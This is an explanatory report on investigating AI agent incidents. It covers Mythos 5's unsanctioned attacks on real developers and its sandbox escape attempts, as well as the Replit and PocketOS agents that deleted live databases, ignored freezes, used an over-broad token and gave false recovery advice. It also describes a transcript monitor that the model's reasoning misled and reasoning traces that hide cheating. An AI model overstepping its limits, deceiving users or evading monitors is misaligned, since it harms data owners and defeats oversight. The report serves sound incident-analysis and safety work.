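The evidence suggests that the misconfigured connection and the model's disposition were both necessary for the Mythos 5 incident. The model almost certainly could not have reached the public repository without the connection. Even with it, a model with a different disposition would probably not have put the package there, since most of the other models usually declined at the decisive point. This second claim is an inference from short, artificial reruns, though the differences between models are large.

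An incident at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, further separates the two causes. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 such actions, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, which was its standard practice at the time, so the actions did not result from a misconfigured connection.

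The misconfiguration was therefore necessary for the incidents Anthropic reported in July, but this kind of behavior can occur without it. That matters to ordinary deployers because they usually connect agents to live systems on purpose. But Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in the other 34 runs, so an open connection and a troublesome disposition together did not make harm certain.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resampled the worst of the AISI runs, in which the model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer into accepting it. They stopped the run just before the model submitted the code, then edited the summary that served as its memory, adding up to 16 statements that suggested or stated that the developer was a real person with no part in the test. With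 about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every rerun. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 reruns.

Anthropic had stopped Mythos 5 with one plain line, so the results seem to conflict. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic's line appeared in the latest output, before the model had committed to its plan, while the AISI edits appeared in a summary of an attack already well under way. The fading effect of the scope reminder suggests that both differences would matter. But the two experiments also differ in other ways, and nobody has varied the timing alone.

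UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treats the model's behavior as part of the incident, along with the security of the test. AISI concluded that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". This is the tool view's argument for hard limits, and AISI accepted it while still investigating why the model had acted as it did.

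The causes can also interact. Anthropic checked whether its safeguards would have caught the July incidents if they had been running. The filters on its public models, which block hacking requests, would have stopped all three incidents. A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterward, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. In the Swiss cheese model, failures in separate defenses line up by chance, but here the same faulty reasoning that accompanied the attack would also have made the monitor fail.

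### Repeating the behavior in simulated tests

Resampling starts in the middle of a bad run, so Anthropic also built simulated exercises that models worked through from the beginning. In one exercise, the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

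In July, Anthropic had proposed making the scope clear in the instructions, writing that the incidents would likely not have begun if this had been done. But Mythos 5 had a stated scope in the simulated exercise and usually broke it. A scope statement may still reduce the risk, but these figures give little reason to rely on one.

The rates need careful interpretation because an automated auditor was actively trying to draw out bad behavior, and in every run with severe harm the model had also written, correctly, that something about its situation was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues ran a similar set of 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Their AISI measure is narrower than Anthropic's, which partly explains why the figures for the newer models are so much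 lower, but both teams found Mythos 5 far worse than its successors.

The successors may not have improved as much as that suggests. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. A model may behave better when it suspects a test than it does at work. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests.

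Nearly all of this evidence comes from exercises in which the model is told to hack into something. Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. One of its own experiments gives some reason for doubt, because the tasks were general software, data and operations work that a model could finish only by breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's text identifies Mythos 5 as the most likely to try, but its chart shows 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The tasks were deliberately made impossible to finish inside the sandbox, and nobody knows how often agents in ordinary companies face similar ones.

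The grading is another source of error, because models did most of the classifying and Anthropic's staff could not check every judgment. At action 67, for example, Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in about 45% of unedited reruns by one measure and took the next step in about 77% by another. The company therefore advises readers to trust comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, and the main findings about Mythos 5 are such comparisons.

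### Where the disposition came from

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Graders flagged mild forms of it in roughly 2 to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes. The rate did not rise during training, which suggests training was not steadily rewarding it. Several older models scored worse than Mythos 5 on a separate test of biased reasoning, so this flaw alone doesn't explain why Mythos 5 did so badly in the exercises.

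The search did uncover a decision that probably contributed to the break-ins. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practiced on some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and on those it earned a reward only if it accepted failure. Staff had weak evidence that these tasks made the model lazy. Training for the second version omitted them and also penalized unnecessary questions to the user. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

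Anthropic now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a copy of the model from midway through training a wider set of such tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, that copy averaged 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Anthropic hasn't reported what effect the penalty for asking questions had, although an agent that asks less often gives people fewer chances to correct it.

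In Reason's terms, the choice of version was a latent condition, a defensible decision whose consequences the people making it could not foresee. An investigator who stopped at the misconfigured connection would never have looked for that decision. The finding about the model's own behavior led investigators back to a human decision and to a fix that only the developer could make.

### Outside checks

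Anthropic chose which moments to resample, wrote the edits, designed the graders and sells the models, including the newer ones that performed better. Its willingness to revise the July account and to publish the Mythos 5 transcript counts in its favor. The AISI investigation is the best outside support so far because it reached similar conclusions about a separate incident, but it was not fully independent, since the two teams shared and discussed their findings while they worked.

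METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents. The agreement gives METR eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. It also gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts. According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to establish which "motives" drove an agent's misbehavior and how training and deployment produced them.

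As of November 23, 2026, METR's list of publications included no report on the Claude break-ins. Two of its other publications are easy to mistake for one. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) is about OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face attack. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on a document that Anthropic had written, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. With its current access, METR could rerun the models from moments that Anthropic did not choose, and ask the employees who preferred the second version of Mythos 5 what they knew about the first.

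## What logs and an agent's own explanations can prove

Few organizations can investigate an agent the way Anthropic investigated Claude, because they don't own the model and keep only part of the record. Often their first evidence is the apology the agent writes when someone asks what happened, and people repeat it as the explanation. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologized. Two earlier deletions, at Replit and PocketOS, produced enough first-hand statements to compare each agent's apology with other evidence.

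### The records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues group causes into how the agent was built, the circumstances it acted in, and its own errors. For each kind of cause, they list the records an investigator could use to test for it. The table restates their list as questions.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Instructions from the user and the developer | Did anyone request the harmful action, or forbid it? |
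| Files, web pages and tool results that the agent received | Did wrong, missing or planted information mislead it? |
| Scaffolding logs | Did the surrounding code drop an error message or fail to block a command? |
| The agent's commands, with times | What did it do, and in what order? |
| Reasoning trace | Did it miss a warning, misread it, or notice it and continue? |
| Exact model version and settings | Does the same model do the same thing again? |
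| Change logs | Did a recent update introduce the problem? |
| Tool permissions and credentials | Could the agent do more than its task required, and how did it get that access? |
| State of each tool before, during and after | Was the database live, and was the data still there? |

The last row is easy to overlook because the agent's own log may not cover it. An agent that operates a browser may leave only screenshots, which may not show whether the agent or its user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

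Much of this material is private, so Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports contain redacted logs and the exact model version, while developers and deployers keep the full records and give them to investigators on request.

### Records that expire and models that change

Developers delete logs to protect privacy and save storage. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they store nothing unless the law requires it.

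Thirty days of retention is enough for harm that people notice quickly, such as a deleted database, but too short for harm that nobody notices, such as an agent copying data to the wrong place. Anthropic overlooked its January 2026 break-in until after its July search, and it still had the transcript only because the incident happened in its own tests. Under zero retention, the developer keeps no copy, so the investigator depends on whatever the deployer saved. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that developers extend when an inquiry begins, with longer storage for agents that do riskier work, such as handling money.

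Some retention policies set no fixed period. Anysphere, which makes the coding agent Cursor, says in its Slack listing that it keeps customer data while an account is active or while it has a contractual or legal need, and destroys unused data "at the earliest reasonable opportunity". A customer cannot tell from this whether the log of a particular session still exists.

An investigator cannot repeat an agent's decision without the model that made it, even with a complete log. A model's behavior comes from its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. For most commercial models, only the developer has the parameters, and customers send requests to its servers. If the developer retires the model, customers can no longer run it. The replacement has different parameters, so testing it shows only its own behavior. That behavior can differ greatly from the original's, as it did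 when Anthropic put other Claude models in Mythos 5's position.

The scaffolding and settings matter too, including temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words. A deployer who recorded only "Claude" or "Cursor" could rerun the right model with different instructions and wrongly conclude that the incident was a fluke.

Missing records can also influence which view of the agent an investigator takes. The tool view depends most on records of permissions and commands, which usually survive in the deployer's systems, while the actor view depends more on reasoning traces and reruns, which often require the developer's help. Investigators may therefore blame an access setting because it is the only cause they can still examine.

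### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that builds software from a user's plain-language requests, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, a venture investor who founded the software business community SaaStr, spent about 100 hours building an app with it. On July 17, his eighth day, he complained that the agent kept "covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

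The agent then deleted the app's live database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software. The app was a demonstration, but the database held real records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. According to SaaStr, the instructions that the agent disregarded included eleven warnings in capital letters.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment". It named the command it had run, "npm run db:push", and said it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty, as heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports from Lemkin's screenshots. When asked to score its behavior, it rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware.

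This confession leaves the order of events unclear. If the database looked empty before the agent ran the command, something else may have already deleted the data, or the agent may have misread a failed query and then destroyed intact data. A timestamped database log would distinguish these possibilities, so investigators would know whether to look for an earlier deletion or for the reason a failed query looked like an empty database.

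The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he later did. Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The Stack criticized his "blithe acceptance" of what the agent had told him.

Lemkin's company, SaaStr, which owned the data, named five problems. SaaStr says the biggest was that Replit used a single database for testing and for the live app, which Lemkin had not realized. The others were the broken freeze, the agent's false statements, its lack of access to Replit's documentation, and the absence of a mode for planning without changing anything.

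Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, largely agreed about the database. He wrote that an agent in development had deleted live data, that this "should never be possible", and that Replit had begun to separate the development and live databases. He said the agent gave false advice about recovery because it lacked "the proper internal docs". The missing documentation explains why the agent didn't know the right answer, but not why it answered confidently instead of saying it didn't know.

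Replit was both the tool maker and the hosting company, so no separate host could dispute its account. Anthropic supplied the model. According to heise, Lemkin was by then apparently using Claude 4 Sonnet instead of Claude Opus 4 because of cost and performance. To rerun the decision, an investigator would have to confirm which model was active when the agent issued the command.

In a post quoted by NDTV, Masad also promised a postmortem to "determine exactly what happened", but he announced the main repair, separate development and live databases, at the same time. This was reasonable because separate databases would have protected the data whatever the agent's reason. Replit now states in its documentation that its agent cannot modify the live database. However, when a user publishes an app, any tables or columns that the agent deleted from the development database are also deleted from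 the live one, so the agent can still cause a loss if the user publishes without checking.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking-management software for car-rental companies. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's live database from the servers of its hosting company, Railway. Anysphere makes Cursor, but the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) describes it as Railway's product. An investigator who relied on the report would ask Railway for logs that only Anysphere or PocketOS could have.

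The founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent had been doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the software, when a credential failed to match. According to Crane, it decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage. It searched for an API token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

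The backups seemed to have gone too, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. Customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing". Live Science used the second phrase in its headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

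Crane blamed companies more than the agent. He called the event a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure of backup design, and left the question of the model's responsibility for later. In his view, Cursor's advertised protections against destructive commands did not work, and Railway allowed deletion without confirmation, issued tokens with far too much power, and kept backups in the same volume as the data.

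Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old part of Railway's system that lacked the usual delay on deletions. According to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway engineer Abdelwahab, customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it, but deletions through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay there too, so that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" cannot erase data in one step, as Railway (2026) put it in its product notes.

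Cooper's wording places the cause with the customer, but Railway repaired its own system. Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage had the same mismatch between stated cause and repair. Railway was more open than Amazon about the condition it had created. It published the command and explained why its system ran it.

The two accounts conflict on two points. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower tokens, including some limited to one project or environment, but conceded that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. Both can be partly right, because a token limited to one project might still permit deletions within it. Crane also believed that the recent backups were gone, but they had only looked unavailable in Railway's interface, and Railway kept separate disaster backups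 elsewhere. Both men later said that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper contacting Crane.

An explanation from Anysphere, which makes Cursor, would have been the most useful for understanding the agent. ABC News asked both Cursor and Anthropic for comment and printed no reply from either. According to a reply in *Critical incident*, a Cursor support forum thread about a different deletion, Cursor's protection for outside files limits its editing tools but not terminal commands. The PocketOS agent also used a terminal-style command, so an investigator should ask whether any of Cursor's protections covered it.

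### What a confession can and cannot establish

When Crane asked his question, the model generated an answer from the text of the session, which included its instructions, its earlier commands and his question. Language models do not store a memory of making a decision that they can consult later. The model might interpret the session text better than an outsider, because it processes the words in much the same way as before, but its answer need not reflect the processing that produced the delete command.

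An investigator could test how much an agent's confession adds to the transcript by giving the same transcript to a different model and telling it that it took the actions. If the second model writes an equally convincing confession, the original confession probably contains little beyond what anyone could infer from the transcript.

The questioner also influences the answer. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's answers about possible harm changed when the question included a promise of privacy. Crane and Lemkin were understandably angry, and models tend to agree with their users. An agent that has just lost someone's data will probably produce an apology, because people in that position apologize. "Panicked" is a normal word in a human apology, so an agent's use of it isn't evidence that anything like panic occurred in the model.

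The PocketOS confession is still useful if an investigator separates its claims:

- The agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything. The instructions in the log can confirm this.
- It wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation. A list of the pages and files it opened can confirm this too.
- It wrote that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. The rule it quoted concerns git, a program for tracking changes to code, and does not mention databases. Deleting the volume violated the rule's evident purpose but not its wording, so PocketOS or Cursor might need to broaden the rule.
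- It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. No command can confirm what it assumed, although a note to that effect in its reasoning before the deletion would support the claim.

The last claim matters most for the remedy. A clear label might have stopped the agent if it took the volume for a test copy, but might have made no difference if it never considered which copy it was deleting. Crane published the command and the confession, but not what the agent wrote before it acted.

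Users often skip this work. In *Dropping my local db, even with instructions to avoid destructive operations*, a Cursor user describes the fault by writing "I will let the response from the chat speak for itself" and pasting in the agent's apology. The apology names the command that erased the data, so an engineer knows what to look for. A useful report would also include the instructions and output the agent saw just before running that command.

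### Whether the reasoning trace is more reliable

A model writes its reasoning trace before anyone knows the outcome, so hindsight and an angry user cannot influence it as they can a confession. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent wrote out its plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code, and then did so. But a trace can omit what caused the action.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' reasoning traces omit something that influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful trace should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and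 DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The traces that omitted the hint were longer on average, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is faithful.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the hints almost every time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned doing so in under 2% of their reasoning traces. An investigator reading the other traces would have found ordinary arguments for wrong answers.

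These results may understate how much traces reveal about longer tasks. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) reports tests with hints that took several steps to use. Models that needed to write out those steps almost always revealed that they were using the hint. If the same holds for PocketOS, a trace would probably show the agent searching for a token and composing its request. Choosing to delete the volume instead of asking Crane did not require long reasoning, so the trace might not show why the agent made that choice.

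In the hint experiments, the trace left out something that affected the answer. The trace in the 2026 experiments on Mythos 5 did include the possibility that the target was real, but that possibility had little effect on the action. Investigators therefore can't assume that a consideration mattered just because the model discussed it at length.

Training can also make traces less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research by Baker and colleagues (2025), which found that penalizing models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behavior. A clean trace is weaker evidence if the developer trained the model to produce clean traces, so investigators have another reason to want the developer's change logs.

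### How human witnesses compare

People are also unreliable about what they saw and why they acted. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going. Students estimated about 41 miles per hour when the question used the word "smashed" and about 32 when it used "contacted". In a second experiment, the film showed no broken glass, but a week later students whose question had used "smashed" were more than twice as likely to report seeing some as those whose question had used "hit".

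Another experiment is closer to the case of an agent explaining its own actions. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. Sometimes the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Many of those who didn't notice gave fluent reasons for a choice they had not made, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

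A human witness may remember things that appear in no log, such as a manager's remark in the corridor or an alarm that everyone had learned to ignore. An agent usually can't, because its knowledge of the incident comes from its transcript and any files or summaries it saved.

Questioning a person can alter the memory, as Loftus and Palmer found, so the first interview can affect every later one. Investigators can avoid this problem with an agent if they have a saved transcript and the original model. They can put a neutral question to one copy and a leading question to another, and neither interview will affect the other. If the answers differ, the investigators learn how much the wording contributed. Crane's question to his agent was a single interview, conducted after the loss.

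### Ranking the evidence

The following order applies to an inquiry into why an agent acted and what let the action do harm.

1. Logs from systems outside the agent, such as a hosting company's record of a request or a database's own history, come first. They show what happened and when, and the agent cannot rewrite them unless someone has given it access.
2. The agent's recorded inputs, instructions, permissions and settings show what it could have known and done. They rank just below outside logs because they often come from the scaffolding, which may itself have failed.
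3. Reruns of the same model version are the best evidence about causes inside the agent, because they test an explanation directly. They depend on the first two kinds of record, and on the developer having kept the model.
4. Reasoning traces from before the action are useful for finding explanations to test. An explicit plan that matches the later commands is fairly strong evidence, while the absence of a plan or a doubt is weak evidence.
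5. Statements from the owner, tool maker and host come after the event from parties with money and reputations at stake. They deserve more weight when a company admits a weakness of its own, as Railway did, and they may be the only source on deadlines, approvals and design choices.
6. The agent's later confession is a source of leads. Investigators should check each claim against the log and give little weight to the motives it describes.
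7. Secondhand accounts come last, since they can turn a confession or an owner's interpretation into an apparently settled cause. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". A researcher who counted such entries to learn why agents fail would partly be counting how their owners and reporters had described them.

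## How to divide causation among people, agents and conditions

People who agree on every fact of an incident can still disagree about how much each factor contributed to it. At the ticket company, the developer might point to the permissions that let the agent delete live orders, while the team that set the permissions points to the agent. Computer scientists, statisticians and philosophers have worked out exact definitions of causation that apply to such disputes and rule out some bad arguments. But before using one, an investigator must choose which factors to list and what to compare them with. The three views of the agent differ mainly in those choices.

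### The but-for test

Courts often use the but-for test, under which a factor caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose, to simplify, that the ticket company lost its orders because three conditions were all met: the agent issued the deletion, its account had permission to delete live databases, and no reviewer blocked the command. If any one of these had been absent, the orders would have survived, so all three are but-for causes.

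When an incident required both an agent's command and broad permissions, both are causes, and showing that one was necessary doesn't rule out the other. Developers commonly argue that the permissions were the real cause because the agent could have done nothing without them. They are right that the agent needed the permissions, but the platform team can also correctly reply that the permissions would have done nothing without the agent's command.

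The but-for test fails when two factors are each enough to cause the loss. Suppose two agents are clearing storage and both send a command to delete the same database at the same moment. If either command had not been sent, the other would still have deleted the database, so by this test neither command caused the loss. Companies that run many copies of one model should expect such cases, since the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

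*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a related failure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, although most people would call it the cause.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, published a definition in 2001 that handles these cases, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. An investigator who uses it first builds a model of the incident. The model is a list of variables, such as whether each agent sent a command, with a rule for how each variable depends on the others. In the 2015 version, a factor is an actual cause of the harm if it meets three conditions:

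1. The factor and the harm both occurred.
2. The investigator can hold some of the other variables at the values they actually had, possibly none of them, so that changing the factor then removes the harm.
3. The factor includes nothing unnecessary. Without this condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause of a forest fire.

The second condition distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's in the bottle example. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so the investigator may hold that fact fixed. If Suzy had then not thrown, the bottle would have stayed whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw does not pass the same test, because Suzy's rock would have hit the bottle whatever he did.

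The ticket company could treat its two deletion commands in the same way if its records show that the first destroyed the database and the second returned an error. A list of commands alone would not be enough. *AUDITA* (Du and Chen, 2026), which proposes an auditing system for groups of agents and robots, simulated pairs of accidents in which the command records were identical but the second command took effect in only one. Methods that read only the command records had to give the same verdict on both accidents, so they were wrong about one.

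If both commands took effect together, whether each counts as a cause depends on which version of the definition is used. Under Halpern's 2015 version, the two commands together are the cause, and each is only "part of a cause". Under the two earlier versions, each command is a cause by itself, because the investigator may suppose that the other did not happen. Halpern sees some merit in both results and writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any one definition is right.

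The choice of variables in a causal model also affects what counts as a cause. Halpern considers a forest fire in which lightning struck and an arsonist dropped a match, and either alone would have been enough to start the fire. If the model includes only whether the forest burned, the lightning and the match are each part of a cause. If it also includes how the fire started (by lightning alone, by the match alone, or by both), each is a full cause. Two investigators with the same log can therefore reach different findings because one of them modeled the incident in more detail.

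In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) conceded that structural equations were not enough and added a theory of what normally happens. Failures to act show why some such theory is necessary. The orders would have survived if the missing reviewer had blocked the command, and also if a passing accountant had unplugged the server. An incident report would mention only the reviewer, because reviewing commands was the reviewer's job.

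### Scoring each factor

Calling a factor a cause does not show whether it was decisive or marginal. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* therefore defines a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the factor decisive. A factor that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority scores 1.

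At the ticket company, the scores are as follows.

| Case | Each deletion command | Broad permissions | Missing review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent issues the deletion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two agents each issue a sufficient deletion | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The scores in each row add up to three because a degree of responsibility is not a share of a fixed total. A score of 1 means that changing that factor alone would have prevented the harm. With two agents, correcting one would not have saved the orders, but narrowing the permissions would have. This supports the tool view's preference for hard limits, at least as a first repair.

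The score is a poor measure of how badly an agent behaved. If ten agents had sent the command, each would score 1/10, although none was more careful than the single agent that scores 1. A developer could use this to make each copy of a model look insignificant. Investigators can prevent that by treating the model's tendency to delete as one factor that all ten copies share. If no copy of a better-trained model would have sent the command, that factor scores 1.

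Investigators who want shares that add up to 100% can use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group produces together. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for finding which step made an agent fail, uses it where steps interact. The investigator imagines adding the factors one at a time in every possible order, and each factor's share is the fraction of orders in which adding it brings about the harm. With one agent, the command, the permissions and the missing review each receive a third. With two agents, the permissions and the missing review receive 5/12 each and each command receives 1/12, so adding a second reckless agent cuts the agents' combined share from a third to a sixth.

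These shares also depend on how finely the investigator divides the list of factors. If the investigator splits "missing review" into "nobody had to approve the command" and "nobody was watching the log", and either safeguard would have stopped the deletion, there are four necessary factors instead of three. The single agent's share falls from a third to a quarter, though the incident hasn't changed. A company that sells agents and writes its own incident reports could therefore reduce the agent's share by describing the other conditions in more detail.

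Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they could have expected to bear, given what they believed before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. An investigator can assess blame using what a person actually believed or what they should have known, and the two may give very different results for a doctor who never read about a drug's side effects. Neither responsibility nor blame, as defined here, takes into account a person's intentions or the other actions they could have taken, though Chockler and Halpern accept that a moral judgment must consider both.

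An agent's degree of blame is hard to calculate because investigators rarely know what the agent believed. They can more easily establish what it should have concluded from its inputs, because the inputs are in the log.

### Causes that only raise the odds

The examples so far assume that investigators know what would have happened without the factor. With agents, they usually have only rates, because a model's actions vary from run to run. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, analyze a measure they can use here, the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the harm would not have happened without the factor, given that the factor and the harm both occurred. Under two assumptions it equals (p1 − p0)/p1, where p1 is the rate of harm with the factor and p0 is the rate without it.

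Suppose the ticket company finds that its agent deletes a live database in 30% of situations like this one, and that an engineer would do so in 1%. The probability of necessity is (0.30 − 0.01)/0.30, or 97%, so the deletion almost certainly would not have happened if an engineer had been given the job. If the company instead compares its agent with a rival product that deletes in 20% of such situations, the probability for the same incident and log is (0.30 − 0.20)/0.30, or 33%.

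Both figures are correct. A manager needs the first to decide whether agents should clear storage at all, and the second to choose between two agents. A third comparison, with leaving the old databases in place, gives 100%. Amazon claimed that any tool could have caused its outage, but did not give the rates needed for any such comparison.

The formula's first assumption, called exogeneity, is that nothing else explains the difference in rates. If the company gives its agents the messiest databases and its engineers the tidy ones, some of the gap between 30% and 1% comes from the databases. Investigators can avoid this by presenting the same recorded situations to agents and engineers.

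The second assumption is monotonicity, which means that the factor never prevents the harm. Here, it requires that the alternative would never delete a database that the company's agent would have left alone. That is plausible if the alternative is a careful engineer but doubtful if it is a rival agent, because Anthropic's reruns showed that different models fail in different places.

If monotonicity fails, the formula gives only the lowest possible value. For the rival agent, the true figure could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. It would be 80% if the two agents' choices were unrelated, because the rival would have left the database alone four times in five. For the engineer, the range is 97% to 100%. Only the comparison with the engineer therefore supports a firm conclusion without assuming monotonicity.

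Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a factor to more than double the risk before holding someone responsible, because the formula then gives a probability above 50%. The agent easily meets this threshold when compared with an engineer, since it deletes 30 times as often, but not when compared with its rival, since it deletes only 1.5 times as often. The probability that the choice of agent made a difference could still be above 50%, because the true probability may be well above the formula's result.

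The company's agent could not have deleted the database without the broad permissions, so the permissions have a 100% probability of necessity. Because these probabilities can add up to more than 100%, the agent's 97% is not its share of the causation and does not leave 3% for everyone else.

### Finding the decisive step automatically

An agent's log may run to hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried using language models to find the step that went wrong. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 logs of failed tasks that several agents worked on together. Human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. This definition applies the but-for test to individual steps. According to Du and Chen, the best of the original methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right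 step in 14.2%.

Accuracy has since risen. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps how each step used information from earlier steps, then traces how an error spread. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings, a second agent overlooked one film in it, and a later step reported five shared films instead of six. The method correctly picked the second agent's oversight, even though the wrong answer appeared only later.

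With its best-performing model, the method identified the right agent in 72.3% of Who&When logs and the right step in 52.7%. Some of the improvement comes from newer models, since one of the original methods identified the right step in 37.5% when Deng and colleagues ran it on a newer model.

On 300 text logs from a later benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, the method found the right step 80.3% of the time, and the right agent 85.4% of the time in the logs that tested this. *Who&When Pro* creates each of its 12,326 failed runs by replaying the successful beginning of a run and then inserting an error, so the point where the failure began is known. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The simplest method, which has a model read the whole log at once, found about 70% of the steps on this benchmark and less than 18% on Who&When.

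Microsoft researchers define the target differently in *AgentRx*, where annotators mark the first failure from which the agents never recover. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* announced the project with 115 annotated failures and reported that its method was 23.6 percentage points more accurate at locating this step than simply prompting a model. The collection has since grown to 170 failures. Accuracy ranges from about 83% on cloud-service incidents, where the typical log has three steps, to 36% on web and file tasks, where it has 33. Accuracy is therefore lowest on long logs, where investigators would save the most time.

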